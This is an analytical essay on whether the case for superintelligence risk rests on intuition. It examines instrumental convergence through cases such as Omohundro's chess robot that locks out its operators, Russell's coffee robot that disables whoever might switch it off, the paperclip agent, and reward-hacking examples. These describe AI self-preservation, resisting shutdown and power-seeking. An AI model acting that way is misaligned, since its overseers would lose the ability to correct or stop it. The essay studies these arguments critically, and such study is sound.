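# Does the case for superintelligence risk rest on intuition, and how can claims of instrumental convergence be tested?

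## The argument, the instrumental convergence thesis and what counts as an intuition

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with a wide range of final goals would pursue the same instrumental goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to achieve a final goal. For example, someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to win an election will both try to raise money, even if neither cares about money for its own sake. The hypothesis comes up mostly in debates about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI).

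The hypothesis matters because it bears on whether a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive abilities, would be dangerous. Some philosophers and computer scientists think such a system could endanger humanity even if nobody gave it a hostile goal, since a harmless goal might still give it reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. They often argue for this by describing an agent, such as a chess-playing robot or a machine that makes paperclips, and inviting the reader to judge what it would do. The simplest claim of this kind is that agents with most goals would avoid being shut down.

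### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, broke the argument for this risk into six premises and gave each a probability. The systems he considers outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well what they would gain by having power over people. Such systems need not be superintelligent, since they could still be worse than humans at many things. He calls a system misaligned, roughly, when problems with its objectives make it behave in ways its designers did not intend.

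The short labels below come from a critic of the argument, Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

| Premise | Claim about the period up to 2070 | Probability, April 2021 | Uses instrumental convergence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | No |
| Incentives | People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | No |
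| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Yes |
| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Yes |
| Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Only in a strong form |
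| Catastrophe | That loss drastically reduces the value of humanity's long-term future | 95% | No |

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so Carlsmith multiplied them to get about 5 percent. He asked readers not to rely heavily on the number. His central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he was thinking about, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. He also regarded the product as a lower bound, because AI systems could disempower humanity in ways that do not fit all six premises.

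His later figures are higher, though they do not all measure the same thing. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10 percent by 2070, without new figures for the separate premises. Carlsmith (2023), in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, again gave more than 10 percent, but for the chance that he would live to see AI systems permanently disempower the human species. In November 2025, before joining the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he put a "double-digit" probability on AI destroying humanity's entire future. That estimate has no 2070 deadline and covers more than power-seeking.

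Instrumental convergence supports the middle steps of the argument. As Thorstad reads it, the power-seeking premise rests on the claim that power is valuable to agents with many different goals, and the alignment difficulty premise rests on the claim that designers will struggle to find useful goals that power wouldn't help achieve. He adds that the last steps need a stronger claim, that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower everyone. Changing only Carlsmith's 2021 figure for power-seeking, from 65 percent to 10 percent, would lower his overall estimate to about 0.8 percent.

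### Omohundro's drives and the chess robot

The thesis is older than Carlsmith's argument. It appears in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), a paper published in a conference volume in February 2008. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued there that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would show certain drives, by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His list includes drives to improve oneself, to protect one's goals from modification, to avoid harm, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. The claim is very broad, but the exception for explicit counteraction narrows it, so a system that a designer deliberately and successfully trains to accept shutdown is not a counterexample.

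The paper's introduction describes a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off. Omohundro returned to the example in a March 2008 talk, the transcript of which was published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He said that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist being unplugged. A robot that is off can't play chess, so shutdown is a very bad outcome by its own standards, and the robot would act to prevent it.

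The reasoning is easier to inspect with numbers. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome to represent how much an agent wants it. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that the robot's utility is just the number of games it plays this year, and that its operators are on their way to switch it off. If it does nothing, there is a 50 percent chance that they go through with it and the robot plays no games, and a 50 percent chance that they relent and it plays 1,000:

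0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 500

Now suppose it can lock the door first. Locking the door costs it ten games' worth of time and cuts the chance of shutdown to 10 percent:

0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 990 = 891

A robot that maximizes expected utility locks the door. Its utility function doesn't include survival, so staying switched on is a purely instrumental goal.

Simple changes to the example remove the robot's reason to lock the door. If the designers subtract 500 for obstructing the operators, locking the door scores 391 and the robot leaves it open. If the robot's only goal is to finish the game on the board, and the game will end before anyone arrives, both options lead to the same result and it has no reason to lock the door. The calculation therefore applies to one utility function in one situation, and the claim about *most* goals needs a further argument.

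One can also ask why an AI system should maximize expected utility. Omohundro appealed to a theorem from economics that an agent is open to exploitation unless it behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off. He expected self-improving systems to notice such flaws in themselves and remove them where this did not take too many resources. Other people who accept instrumental convergence are less sure that the pressure to remove such flaws is strong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out, about a related argument for having consistent beliefs, that an agent loses little by being inconsistent if it expects to meet no cunning bookmaker or simply refuses to bet. Carlsmith tries to avoid relying on utility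 maximization at all.

### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom gave the thesis its name and standard wording. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) wrote that one can identify several instrumental values that would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, and inferred that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". This combines a claim about what would help an agent with a claim about what agents would do, which Thorstad and others want to keep separate. Bostrom is also slightly inconsistent about how many agents the thesis covers, writing "almost any intelligent agent" just before the formal statement and "many" in the statement itself.

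He names five convergent means:

- Self-preservation: an agent that is still around later can usually do more for its goal.
- Goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent keeps its present final goals: a future self with other goals would work for those instead.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning leads to better decisions.
- Technological perfection: better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent wants.
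- Resource acquisition: most projects need matter, energy, space and time.

Bostrom hedges his claim about self-preservation more than people tend to remember. He argues only that an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future" would care about its survival to some degree, under a fairly wide range of conditions. He also notes that software can copy itself, so a program with an exact duplicate running elsewhere may have little reason to protect any particular machine. For such an agent, he thinks keeping its goals is more fundamental than survival.

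But he doubts that a modest goal makes an agent safe. His example is an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could go on checking that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and it would keep acquiring resources for further checks as long as doing so had no downside and no alternative had higher expected utility. Likewise, if the robot that wanted only to finish its game is 99 percent sure that the game is properly finished, and staying on to check would make it 99.9 percent sure, it has a slight reason to lock the door after all, provided that locking it has no downside.

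Bostrom's other thesis, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and he argues that an agent can use this skill for any end, including counting the grains of sand on a beach or calculating digits of pi. The thesis counters the objection that a system clever enough to overpower humanity would also be wise enough not to want to. It concerns what is possible in principle. It doesn't give the probability that a developer will end up with a system that counts sand, and Bostrom is explicit that it doesn't make any particular goal easy to instil.

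Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, for skill at means-ends reasoning. But they think a system would need a richer kind of intelligence to threaten humanity, one that includes reflecting on its own goals, and that such a system might not keep an arbitrary goal. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) discuss this objection in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk. They answer that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without reflection leading them to give up their goals. This reply seems fair, though human history is only indirect evidence about machines.

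Bostrom's argument depends on both theses. If orthogonality were true and instrumental convergence false, a superintelligence might pursue a bizarre goal without interfering with anyone. If both are true, Bostrom can argue that even a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would often have reason to take resources that humans need and to remove threats to itself.

Carlsmith uses a narrower version. He supposes that a system of the kind he describes is already misaligned, and that some of its misaligned behaviour comes from planning toward a problematic objective with an understanding of what power would bring. He says we should then expect the system, by default, to also seek power in unintended ways on at least some inputs. He calls this an empirical claim and describes an exception, in which a system that runs an electrical grid schemes to send all the electricity to one town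 but never considers plans that involve gaining power over people, perhaps because training taught it to avoid them. He thinks this is possible but "a delicate dance", because the system would have to keep overlooking something useful that it is able to see. He lists the step from misaligned planning to power-seeking among the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

### Intuitions, and two uses of a case

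In this debate, an intuition is a judgement about a case that seems right to someone who has not derived it from stated premises. According to Pust (2017), in *Intuitions, philosophical appeals to*, some philosophers take intuitions to be a kind of belief, and others take them to be conscious states with a character of their own. The entry on intuition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good reason for separating intuition from belief. When someone works through a paradox and finds the false premise, that premise will often still seem true to them even though they no longer believe it.

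The method of cases is the practice of supporting or attacking a general claim with judgements about described situations, real or imagined. In the textbook example, someone glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time, and so forms a true belief for a good reason. Most philosophers judge that this person does not know what time it is, and they conclude that knowledge is more than justified true belief. Strohminger, reviewing Edouard Machery's *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, uses the term broadly, for reliance on assumptions about such cases. In a post about the book, Machery reserves the term for the use of cases to assess a claim. He observes that philosophers also use cases to illustrate a theory or to provoke puzzlement, and he finds most uses of cases unobjectionable.

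The chess robot can serve as an illustration or as evidence. In the calculation with the locked door, it is an illustration, because the utilities, the probabilities and the rule for choosing are all stated, and the result follows from them whether or not anyone finds it natural. Replacing the robot with a thermostat or a letter of the alphabet would only make the example less vivid. The robot serves as evidence when a reader simply pictures it, feels sure that it would fight to stay on, and concludes that agents with most goals would do the same. The general claim then rests on the reader's confidence about one imagined machine and an assumption that other agents resemble it.

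Authors do not always make clear which they intend. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, introduced the chess robot with the words "To develop an intuition", which suggests that the robot illustrates an argument he makes on other grounds. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, put the whole case for self-protection into one sentence about chess, and remarked that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble with it while "very smart people" still dispute it. The argument in that sentence is that a machine whose goal is to play good chess has a reason to stay on, because it plays none when it is off. But the child may be responding partly to this argument and partly to a picture of a creature that does not want to die. Omohundro encouraged that picture when he told his 2008 audience that the robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing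 chess".

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has made this an objection. According to Bales and colleagues, he suspects that instrumental convergence seems plausible because people tend to anthropomorphize, that is, to read human motives into things that lack them. Bostrom would share his worry about this habit, though not his conclusion. Bostrom opens his paper with a warning against anthropomorphism, and he dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. He notes that people file tax returns for instrumental reasons, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

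People's intuitions also conflict. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, called the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom "intuitively compelling" but "primarily philosophical", and observed that some people find obvious what others find preposterous. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis might use up the Earth to build computers for the job. Mark Waser expected intelligent systems to become ethical, because cooperation and trade are also useful for almost any goal. He reasoned much as Omohundro did but reached a nearly opposite conclusion. Benson-Tilsen and Soares responded by building a mathematical model and proving theorems about when an agent would trade, seize resources or leave a region alone.

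## Finding the places where the argument relies on a judgement about a case

A proof can replace an intuition only if one knows which claim the intuition was supporting. Authors rarely mark this, so the reader has to work it out for each case. It helps to write down five things:

1. The verdict, as a full sentence. "The robot would resist" is a stronger verdict than "the robot would have a reason to resist".
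2. The premise that the verdict supports.
3. The detail that drives the verdict, meaning the smallest part of the description whose removal would change it.
4. Whether a derivation could replace the verdict, so that it follows from stated goals, probabilities and a rule for choosing.
5. Whether the verdict stays the same when one changes details that the premise doesn't mention.

For the second step, Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people tend to treat as one. Goal realization is the claim that certain means would help to achieve a wide range of goals. Goal pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those means. Catastrophic goal pursuit is the claim that these agents would pursue those means so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

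In the chess robot example, the judgement that the robot locks the door supports the claim about goal pursuit. That judgement depends on the robot's utility counting only games. We can derive it by comparing expected utilities, so we don't need to rely on intuition. But the result reverses if the designers subtract 500 for obstructing the operators. The example therefore supports a claim about *most* goals only if most goals lack such a penalty, and it gives no evidence about whether they do.

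### Five well-known cases

Bostrom describes an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible in the part of the universe it can affect, and another that wants to calculate digits of pi indefinitely. In his 2012 paper, he uses them to illustrate the orthogonality thesis and asks only that the reader can conceive of them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Gallow quotes in *Instrumental Divergence*, Bostrom makes the much stronger claim that the pi agent would often have reason to seize resources and remove threats.

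Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is dead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, asks the reader to picture a map of all possible minds, with every human inside one tiny circle. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, a page on a reference site about AI alignment, begins with a traveller who lands on a distant planet and finds giant metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables. The traveller doesn't know what the structure is for but concludes that intelligent aliens built it.

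| Case | Verdict | Premise it supports | Driving detail | Could a derivation replace it? | Effect of a changed description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip agent | It would turn all the matter it can reach into paperclips | Catastrophic goal pursuit | It wants as many as possible, and nobody can stop it | Yes, for this agent, given its options and their odds | A large enough term for human welfare reverses the verdict |
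| Pi agent | It would gather resources without limit and remove threats | Catastrophic goal pursuit | The task never ends | In part: more computers give more digits, but attacking people has costs and risks | If it wants only a million digits, most of the reason goes |
| Coffee robot | It would disable anyone who might switch it off | Goal pursuit | Disabling people is free and always works | Yes | A large enough risk or penalty reverses the verdict |
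| Map of minds | An AI's motives would probably be unlike ours | Orthogonality, plus a guess about which minds people will build | The human circle is tiny | Only with probabilities for the minds that developers would produce | If developers mostly produce minds near the human circle, the verdict fails |
| Alien pipes | Somebody built this for a purpose | Goal pursuit | The superconducting cables | Yes, with estimates of how often aliens and geology produce cables | With mounds of earth the verdict weakens, since termites build those |

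The pipe example is persuasive, but it supports instrumental convergence less than it seems to, because the traveller reasons from cables to builders and instrumental convergence is a claim about what builders would do. Suppose that only one alien civilization in a hundred lays superconducting cables and that geology never produces them. Anyone who finds cables can then be sure there was a builder, even though 99 percent of builders lay none. Arbital explains the traveller's confidence by saying that many different goals would lead to cables, but the traveller would be just as confident if few goals did.

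Arbital also comes close to defining convergence without relying on cases. Its definition covers all computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long that could serve as practical utility functions. A class of strategies, such as gathering resources, is convergent if it contains the best available policy for at least 90 percent of these programs. Nobody can check the more than 10^300 candidate programs, and the page requires only that "in an intuitive sense it sure looks like" the figure is at least 90 percent. The definition therefore still relies on intuition, but about a whole population of imagined agents instead of a single one.

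Arbital itself offers the caveat that if you want to go to San Francisco, paying $20,000 for a plane ticket beats staying at home, but a $400 ticket is better. Likewise, showing that an agent does better by fighting its operators than by letting them switch it off doesn't show that it would fight, because it might do better still by persuading them to wait or by finishing early.

Yudkowsky's map of possible minds has no scale, because he imagined the sizes of its circles. Even if humans do occupy a tiny share of the possible minds, the important question is which minds developers will produce. Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are like a random draw from the whole space, but he thinks it fair to object that training a system for a task makes a desire to do that task more likely than the alternatives. (Rob Bensinger makes a related argument about randomly drawn *plans*.)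 Bostrom similarly argues that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us but would be close neighbours among all possible minds. His example is a good reason to distrust our sense of how far apart minds are, but it isn't evidence about what people will build. The size of the space also counts against sweeping claims on either side, because a claim about *all* possible minds has many chances to be false, a point made on Arbital.

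A common complaint about the paperclip agent has the same source. In the online discussion *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, one participant accepts that the scenario holds if somebody creates such an AI but says that nobody will. The participant therefore accepts the judgement about the case and disputes its application to real systems. Another participant asks whether the complaint covers only paperclips, or also goals like collecting stamps and generating images. That seems the right question, because few people who use the example are worried about paperclips themselves.

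### The coffee robot and the 2019 debate

Russell's robot is the easiest case to turn into mathematics. He used a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states by its actions and collects a reward in each state. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and nothing for anything else. There is a chance *p* that a human switches it off first, and it has a button that disables the human without losing any reward. Its expected reward is 1 if it presses the button and 1 − *p* if it doesn't. So it presses the button however small *p* is, without any hatred or survival instinct.

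Suppose pressing the button carries a chance *r* that other people stop the robot. Pressing is then worth 1 − *r*, so the robot presses only if *r* is smaller than *p*. If the chance of shutdown *p* is 1 percent and *r* is 5 percent, the robot does better to leave the human alone. If the designers instead subtract a penalty *k* for pressing, the robot presses only if *k* is smaller than *p*.

Much of a well-known argument in September 2019 was about *r* and *k*, though nobody used those letters. Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, had posted an article he wrote with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. It argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread that followed. Russell described his model and called the result "a simple mathematical observation".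 LeCun answered that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguard terms, which amounts to saying that *k* will be large. He added that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. Zador said that killing people invites retaliation, so *r* may be large too.

Russell replied that this was like denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. He was right about the model. But he had also told *Vanity Fair* that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve its own existence, and a model of a machine with one goal and a button it can press without penalty can't establish that for every goal.

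The thread then turned to whether companies would leave out the safeguards. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks some years earlier. Russell took this as proof that a company had put the wrong objective into a powerful system, while LeCun thought it proved that companies correct their mistakes. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of fixing such problems, while Russell was not willing to take the remaining risk.

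Alexander Turner, who blogs as turntrout, was trying at the time to prove instrumental convergence as a theorem. He later called the debate "really, really confused" and said it suffered from a lack of formal grounding. He thought the participants should have fixed an environment and a set of beliefs about the agent's objective, then debated the probability that seeking power is optimal, or that an agent would learn to seek it. (He has since added that his review treats reward functions as if they specified an agent's goals, which he now considers a misconception.) Nobody in the debate asked how often *p* would exceed *r* and *k*, even though a claim about most goals is a claim about how often that happens. Still, part of the disagreement was about how careful companies will be, which no theorem about optimal behaviour would have settled.

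### Russell's cancer cure

A more disturbing case comes from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), which Thorstad quotes at length. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, because someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. Within hours the system has read the biomedical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has given every living human several kinds of tumour, because that is the fastest way to test them.

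The reader has to judge whether the system would do this and whether it would be horrible. Everyone agrees that it would be horrible. Whether the system would do it is a prediction, and the horror of the scene may make that prediction seem better supported than it is. Thorstad treats the case as an illustration of reward mis-specification, in which designers reward a system for something that differs from what they care about. The case therefore supports Carlsmith's premise about the difficulty of alignment more directly than it supports instrumental convergence. It is also relevant to shutdown, since people would presumably try to stop such a system and it would have to prevent them.

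Speed is the system's whole goal, and Russell stipulates that causing mass tumours is the fastest method. If the system also maximizes expected utility and expects to get away with using that method, the prediction follows without the reader having to imagine anything.

The prediction reverses if the goal is changed slightly, to preventing deaths. One death every 3.5 seconds is about 9 million deaths a year. Suppose the mass trials would bring the cure ten years sooner, saving about 90 million lives. If only 2 percent of the world's roughly 8 billion people died of the tumours, the trials would kill 160 million. Preventing deaths was the stated reason for the hurry, and a system with that goal would reject the plan. So the prediction depends on the system adopting the instruction without the reason for it.

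Thorstad doubts that a superintelligence would be so obtuse, and he tried the case on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he describes as far from the best available. He told it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was that it would not, because its goal would be to end suffering and save lives without creating unnecessary harm.

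This is decent evidence that the model understood what a person who gave that instruction would want, but weak evidence about what an agent would *do*. Thorstad's second question named the terrible option, so the model only had to reject it, and a harmful shortcut that nobody mentioned would not have come up. The model also answered as though it had humane goals too, when the case is about a system that has none. And it was describing an imaginary system's choices in a conversation, with no task to complete and no tools to use.

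*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes Yudkowsky and Nate Soares arguing that a chatbot's assurances of friendliness reveal little about its internal state, because its developers trained it until it gave such assurances. Suppose that a safe model would give the reassuring answer 99 percent of the time and a dangerous one 95 percent of the time. Someone who was 50 percent confident that the model is safe should then be about 51 percent confident after hearing that answer.

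Barnett and colleagues object that one could dismiss anybody's good behaviour in this way. A coworker who brings in homemade cookies might be plotting to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. It's true that the mere possibility of bad motives is no reason to believe in them. But people know a lot about their coworkers from other sources, and the coworker's employer didn't train them to bake cookies. Barnett and colleagues make a better point when they mention the millions of people who use AI systems every day, often in situations unlike the training data, because that evidence includes what the systems do as well as what they say about themselves.

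Real systems show milder versions of Russell's problem. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of tomatoes that looked unwatered and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. He accepts these as evidence that some misalignment will occur and go unnoticed, but says no existing example comes close to the degree of misalignment that would lead a system to disempower humanity.

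### The critics' cases

Critics of the thesis use thought experiments too. Gallow imagines an agent called Sia whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Sia has no need to improve her own mind, hoard resources or use your atoms for something else, all of which would only delay the milk.

The phrase "as soon as possible" matters most here. The same requirement made the cancer system monstrous, because its quickest route involved everyone's body, whereas Sia's is a trip to the shop. Her errand is nearly the same as the coffee robot's. If we add a person who may switch Sia off on the way, and a button that disables that person with no downside for Sia, she presses it. The milk case therefore refutes the claim that every agent in every situation would seek resources, but it doesn't show that resource-seeking agents are rare.

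Gallow proves that whenever two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second, but he says this does not count against a thesis about what is *likely*. Similarly, in another of his examples, an agent whose only goal is to kill itself, and which can do so now, has no reason to preserve itself. None of these cases relies on intuition, because the verdicts follow from the goals and options described.

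Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow gives a gentler example, that being a billionaire might help him but he is not at all likely to try to become one, since he would rather have the time. Either example is enough to refute the inference from "this would help" to "the agent will pursue it". The bank example is much weaker as a reason to expect restraint from AI systems, because it depends on Thorstad's decency, and someone who cared only about money and was sure to escape would rob the bank.

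Gallow also finds a hidden judgement in a reply he has heard in conversation, that a superintelligence would be more willing to pursue resources and technology because they would cost it much less. He says a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs would be low has assumed something about the agent's desires. The orthogonality thesis was supposed to discourage such assumptions.

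### Parables in the 2025 book

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will end up with alien preferences and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, reviewed the book harshly. They have a stake in the question, since they say critics accuse their own work of endangering the world.

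They object mainly to the book's method. They write that nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is itself a story, and that one of the book's three parts is entirely about a fictional AI named Sable. By their count, the chapter on why misalignment is likely has a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens watching Earth and more than 1,400 words about an invented company training an AI called Mink, but effectively no empirical research. They find some evidence in the book's online appendix, including constructed tests in which models blackmailed people or chose to let someone die. But they think these behaviours look human rather than alien, and they call the theory unfalsifiable because it makes no clear predictions about systems weaker than a superintelligence.

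In one of their parables, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the suggestion that AI might improve slowly by comparing AI to enslaved dragons, which will roast their captors once grown, whether they grow quickly or slowly, so slow growth wouldn't help. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether the speed of their growth matters. I think the more important problem is that the dragons are hostile from the start and act together. If we replace the dragons with wolves, which people bred over many generations while removing the dangerous ones, slow growth helps a great deal. The parable assumes that developers can't correct AI as it improves, which is what the two sides disagree about.

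The reviewers' own argument also relies on cases. Besides the cookies, they imagine people genetically engineered to be more and more intelligent, and a child raised to think that lending at interest is wrong. Readers of the review also objected that an argument about systems that don't exist yet may have to be partly logical. That objection is fair, but a logical argument needs premises that can be stated, and the reviewers complain that the book's stories make its premises hard to find.

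### Amodei's objection and the replies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, raised a related objection in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. In his summary of the pessimists' argument, developers train a model to achieve many different goals in many environments, gaining power helps with all of them, and so the model learns a general tendency to seek power. He calls this "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" that people mistake for proof. One of its most important hidden assumptions, he says, is that AI models single-mindedly pursue one coherent, narrow goal in a purely consequentialist way, choosing whatever actions best achieve it. Anthropic's researchers have instead found that models pick up many humanlike motivations and characters from the text they learn from, and that later training seems to select among these more than it installs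 a new goal.

Amodei thinks that some of the strange behaviours models develop will be both persistent and destructive, and that this is enough to create a real risk. His examples are also imagined. A model might absorb stories about AI rebellions, decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or conclude that it is in a video game whose aim is to defeat all the other players. But he uses these examples only to show that things *could* go wrong in many ways, and for that they just have to be believable.

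Zvi Mowshowitz called the remark about single-mindedness a clear straw man in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He quotes a statement by Yudkowsky, which the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute posted in response to the essay, that a superintelligence wanting paperclips and staples would act just like one wanting only paperclips. Writers use one goal because it is easier to explain. Yudkowsky is right about the number of goals, since a hundred goals that all need matter and energy are no safer than one. But it matters what the goals are. If one of the hundred is a strong aversion to obstructing the operators, the agent may leave the door open, like the chess robot with the penalty.

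A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *On the Adolescence of Technology* thought that Amodei had described the position fairly but was wrong to call single-mindedness a hidden assumption, since its defenders argue for it. If an agent values several simple things, with diminishing returns on each, it eventually puts nearly all its resources into the one whose returns diminish most slowly, and so looks from the outside like an agent with one goal. Arbital also states explicitly that convergence depends on consequentialism. The more careful sources therefore make these assumptions explicit, although readers can easily miss them in a story about a robot.

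Mowshowitz goes further and says consequentialism isn't needed either, because an agent guided by virtues or rules would also conclude that becoming more powerful is good. He expects a sufficiently advanced AI to "get over" its psychological complexity and act optimally, and says people do this when they become very good at something narrow. He doesn't derive either claim. The comparison with people is also weak, since a chess champion who plays nearly optimal moves usually still has her other values when she leaves the board.

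### Grace's list of gaps

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has a useful way of handling claims like these. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, divides the argument into three parts: superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed, their goals will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe, and such systems would be able to take control of the future. She then lists gaps, and for most of them she describes what the world would look like if the gap mattered. She doesn't claim that nobody can fill them. These are some of the main ones:

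| Gap | What one would see if it matters |
|---|---|
| Systems can work toward goals without maximizing anything | An AI tries to make Walmart profitable but never looks for bizarre ways of doing so |
| The pressures toward goal-directedness may be weak | Companies that want non-agentic systems build them easily, and training never produces an agent by surprise |
| Small differences in values may be harmless | Hearing a system's intentions, you couldn't guess whether it was an AI or a person |
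| Training may get values nearly right | Systems usually care about what people trained them to care about |
| Goals may be short-term | Capable agents have no reason for long-term, large-scale schemes |
| Human power comes mostly from society, not individual intelligence | AI systems outdo the best scientists, but their work is for sale and their owners keep the money |
| People may not trust systems they can't understand | Important jobs often go to people with simpler tools |

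These descriptions are also imagined, but later events can support or undermine them. Grace's picture of weak pressures includes an economy where most demand is for systems that transform an input, for example by turning a prompt into a picture, rather than systems that bring about an outcome. That part already looks dated. Amodei describes excellent engineers handing almost all their coding to AI, and says that more capable models stay coherent over longer tasks.

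Grace also points out a judgement that depends on an odd detail of the case. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile, because a future designed without regard for boredom might consist of one perfect moment repeated forever. She answers that a face without a nose hardly looks like a face either, yet AI systems that learn from photographs almost never leave out the nose. People can leave out a whole component when they write a list from memory, but a system that learns from examples is more likely to get many things slightly wrong, and Yudkowsky's case doesn't cover that kind of error.

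### Premises that still depend on cases alone

Some of the argument no longer relies on imagined cases. We can derive that an expected-utility maximizer with an unfinished goal has a reason to avoid shutdown when doing so requires little sacrifice and is likely to work. The tomato and key experiments are direct evidence that training can produce goals or behaviour that nobody intended.

The claim of catastrophic goal pursuit has much weaker support. Its main support here comes from the paperclip, pi and cancer agents, each of which has a goal that rewards going to extremes and no competing value to hold it back. The claim that more capable systems would lose any competing values they have is also weakly supported. Omohundro's argument about exploitation, even if sound, only gives an agent a reason to be consistent, and an agent can consistently care about people.

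The claim about shutdown rests partly on calculation and partly on judgement about cases. We can calculate whether any particular agent would avoid being shut down, as with the chess robot and the coffee robot. But the claim that agents with "most" goals would do so still rests on a handful of imagined agents, chosen because they illustrate the point well. A better argument would need to specify which goals to consider and how to count them.

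## Deciding how much weight such judgements can bear

The claim that agents with most goals would avoid shutdown still rests partly on judgements about imagined agents, so it matters how reliable such judgements are. Philosophers have argued about this since at least 2001, when Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich published surveys in which people's verdicts on standard cases about knowledge seemed to vary with their ethnic background. Larger studies later failed to reproduce that result, but by then many philosophers were running experiments on how people respond to cases. Most of the cases they use involve things like stopped clocks and runaway trolleys rather than machines.

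### Machery's argument and a superintelligence case

In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds*, Machery argues from these experiments that verdicts on most of the cases studied so far vary with things that have no bearing on the right answer, such as the order in which people read the cases. He infers that these verdicts are unreliable and that verdicts on other cases are probably no better. He concludes that philosophers should suspend judgement about a case unless they know it to be an exception.

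He thinks people are pretty good at telling knowledge from ignorance in ordinary life, but that philosophical cases go wrong because of what he calls their disturbing properties. They describe unusual situations and separate features that normally go together. They also mix relevant content with irrelevant narrative detail, so readers can respond to the detail without noticing.

The shutdown debate raises questions such as whether a superintelligent system that wants only to make paperclips would stop its operators from switching it off.

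This case separates features that normally occur together. Every highly intelligent being we have met also got bored, wanted company and had once been a child. The reader has to imagine intelligence without any of these traits, and has no practice at doing so. The narrative details are also misleading. Paperclips make the system seem mad, and switching it off sounds a little like killing it, but neither impression affects how many more paperclips it would make if it stayed on.

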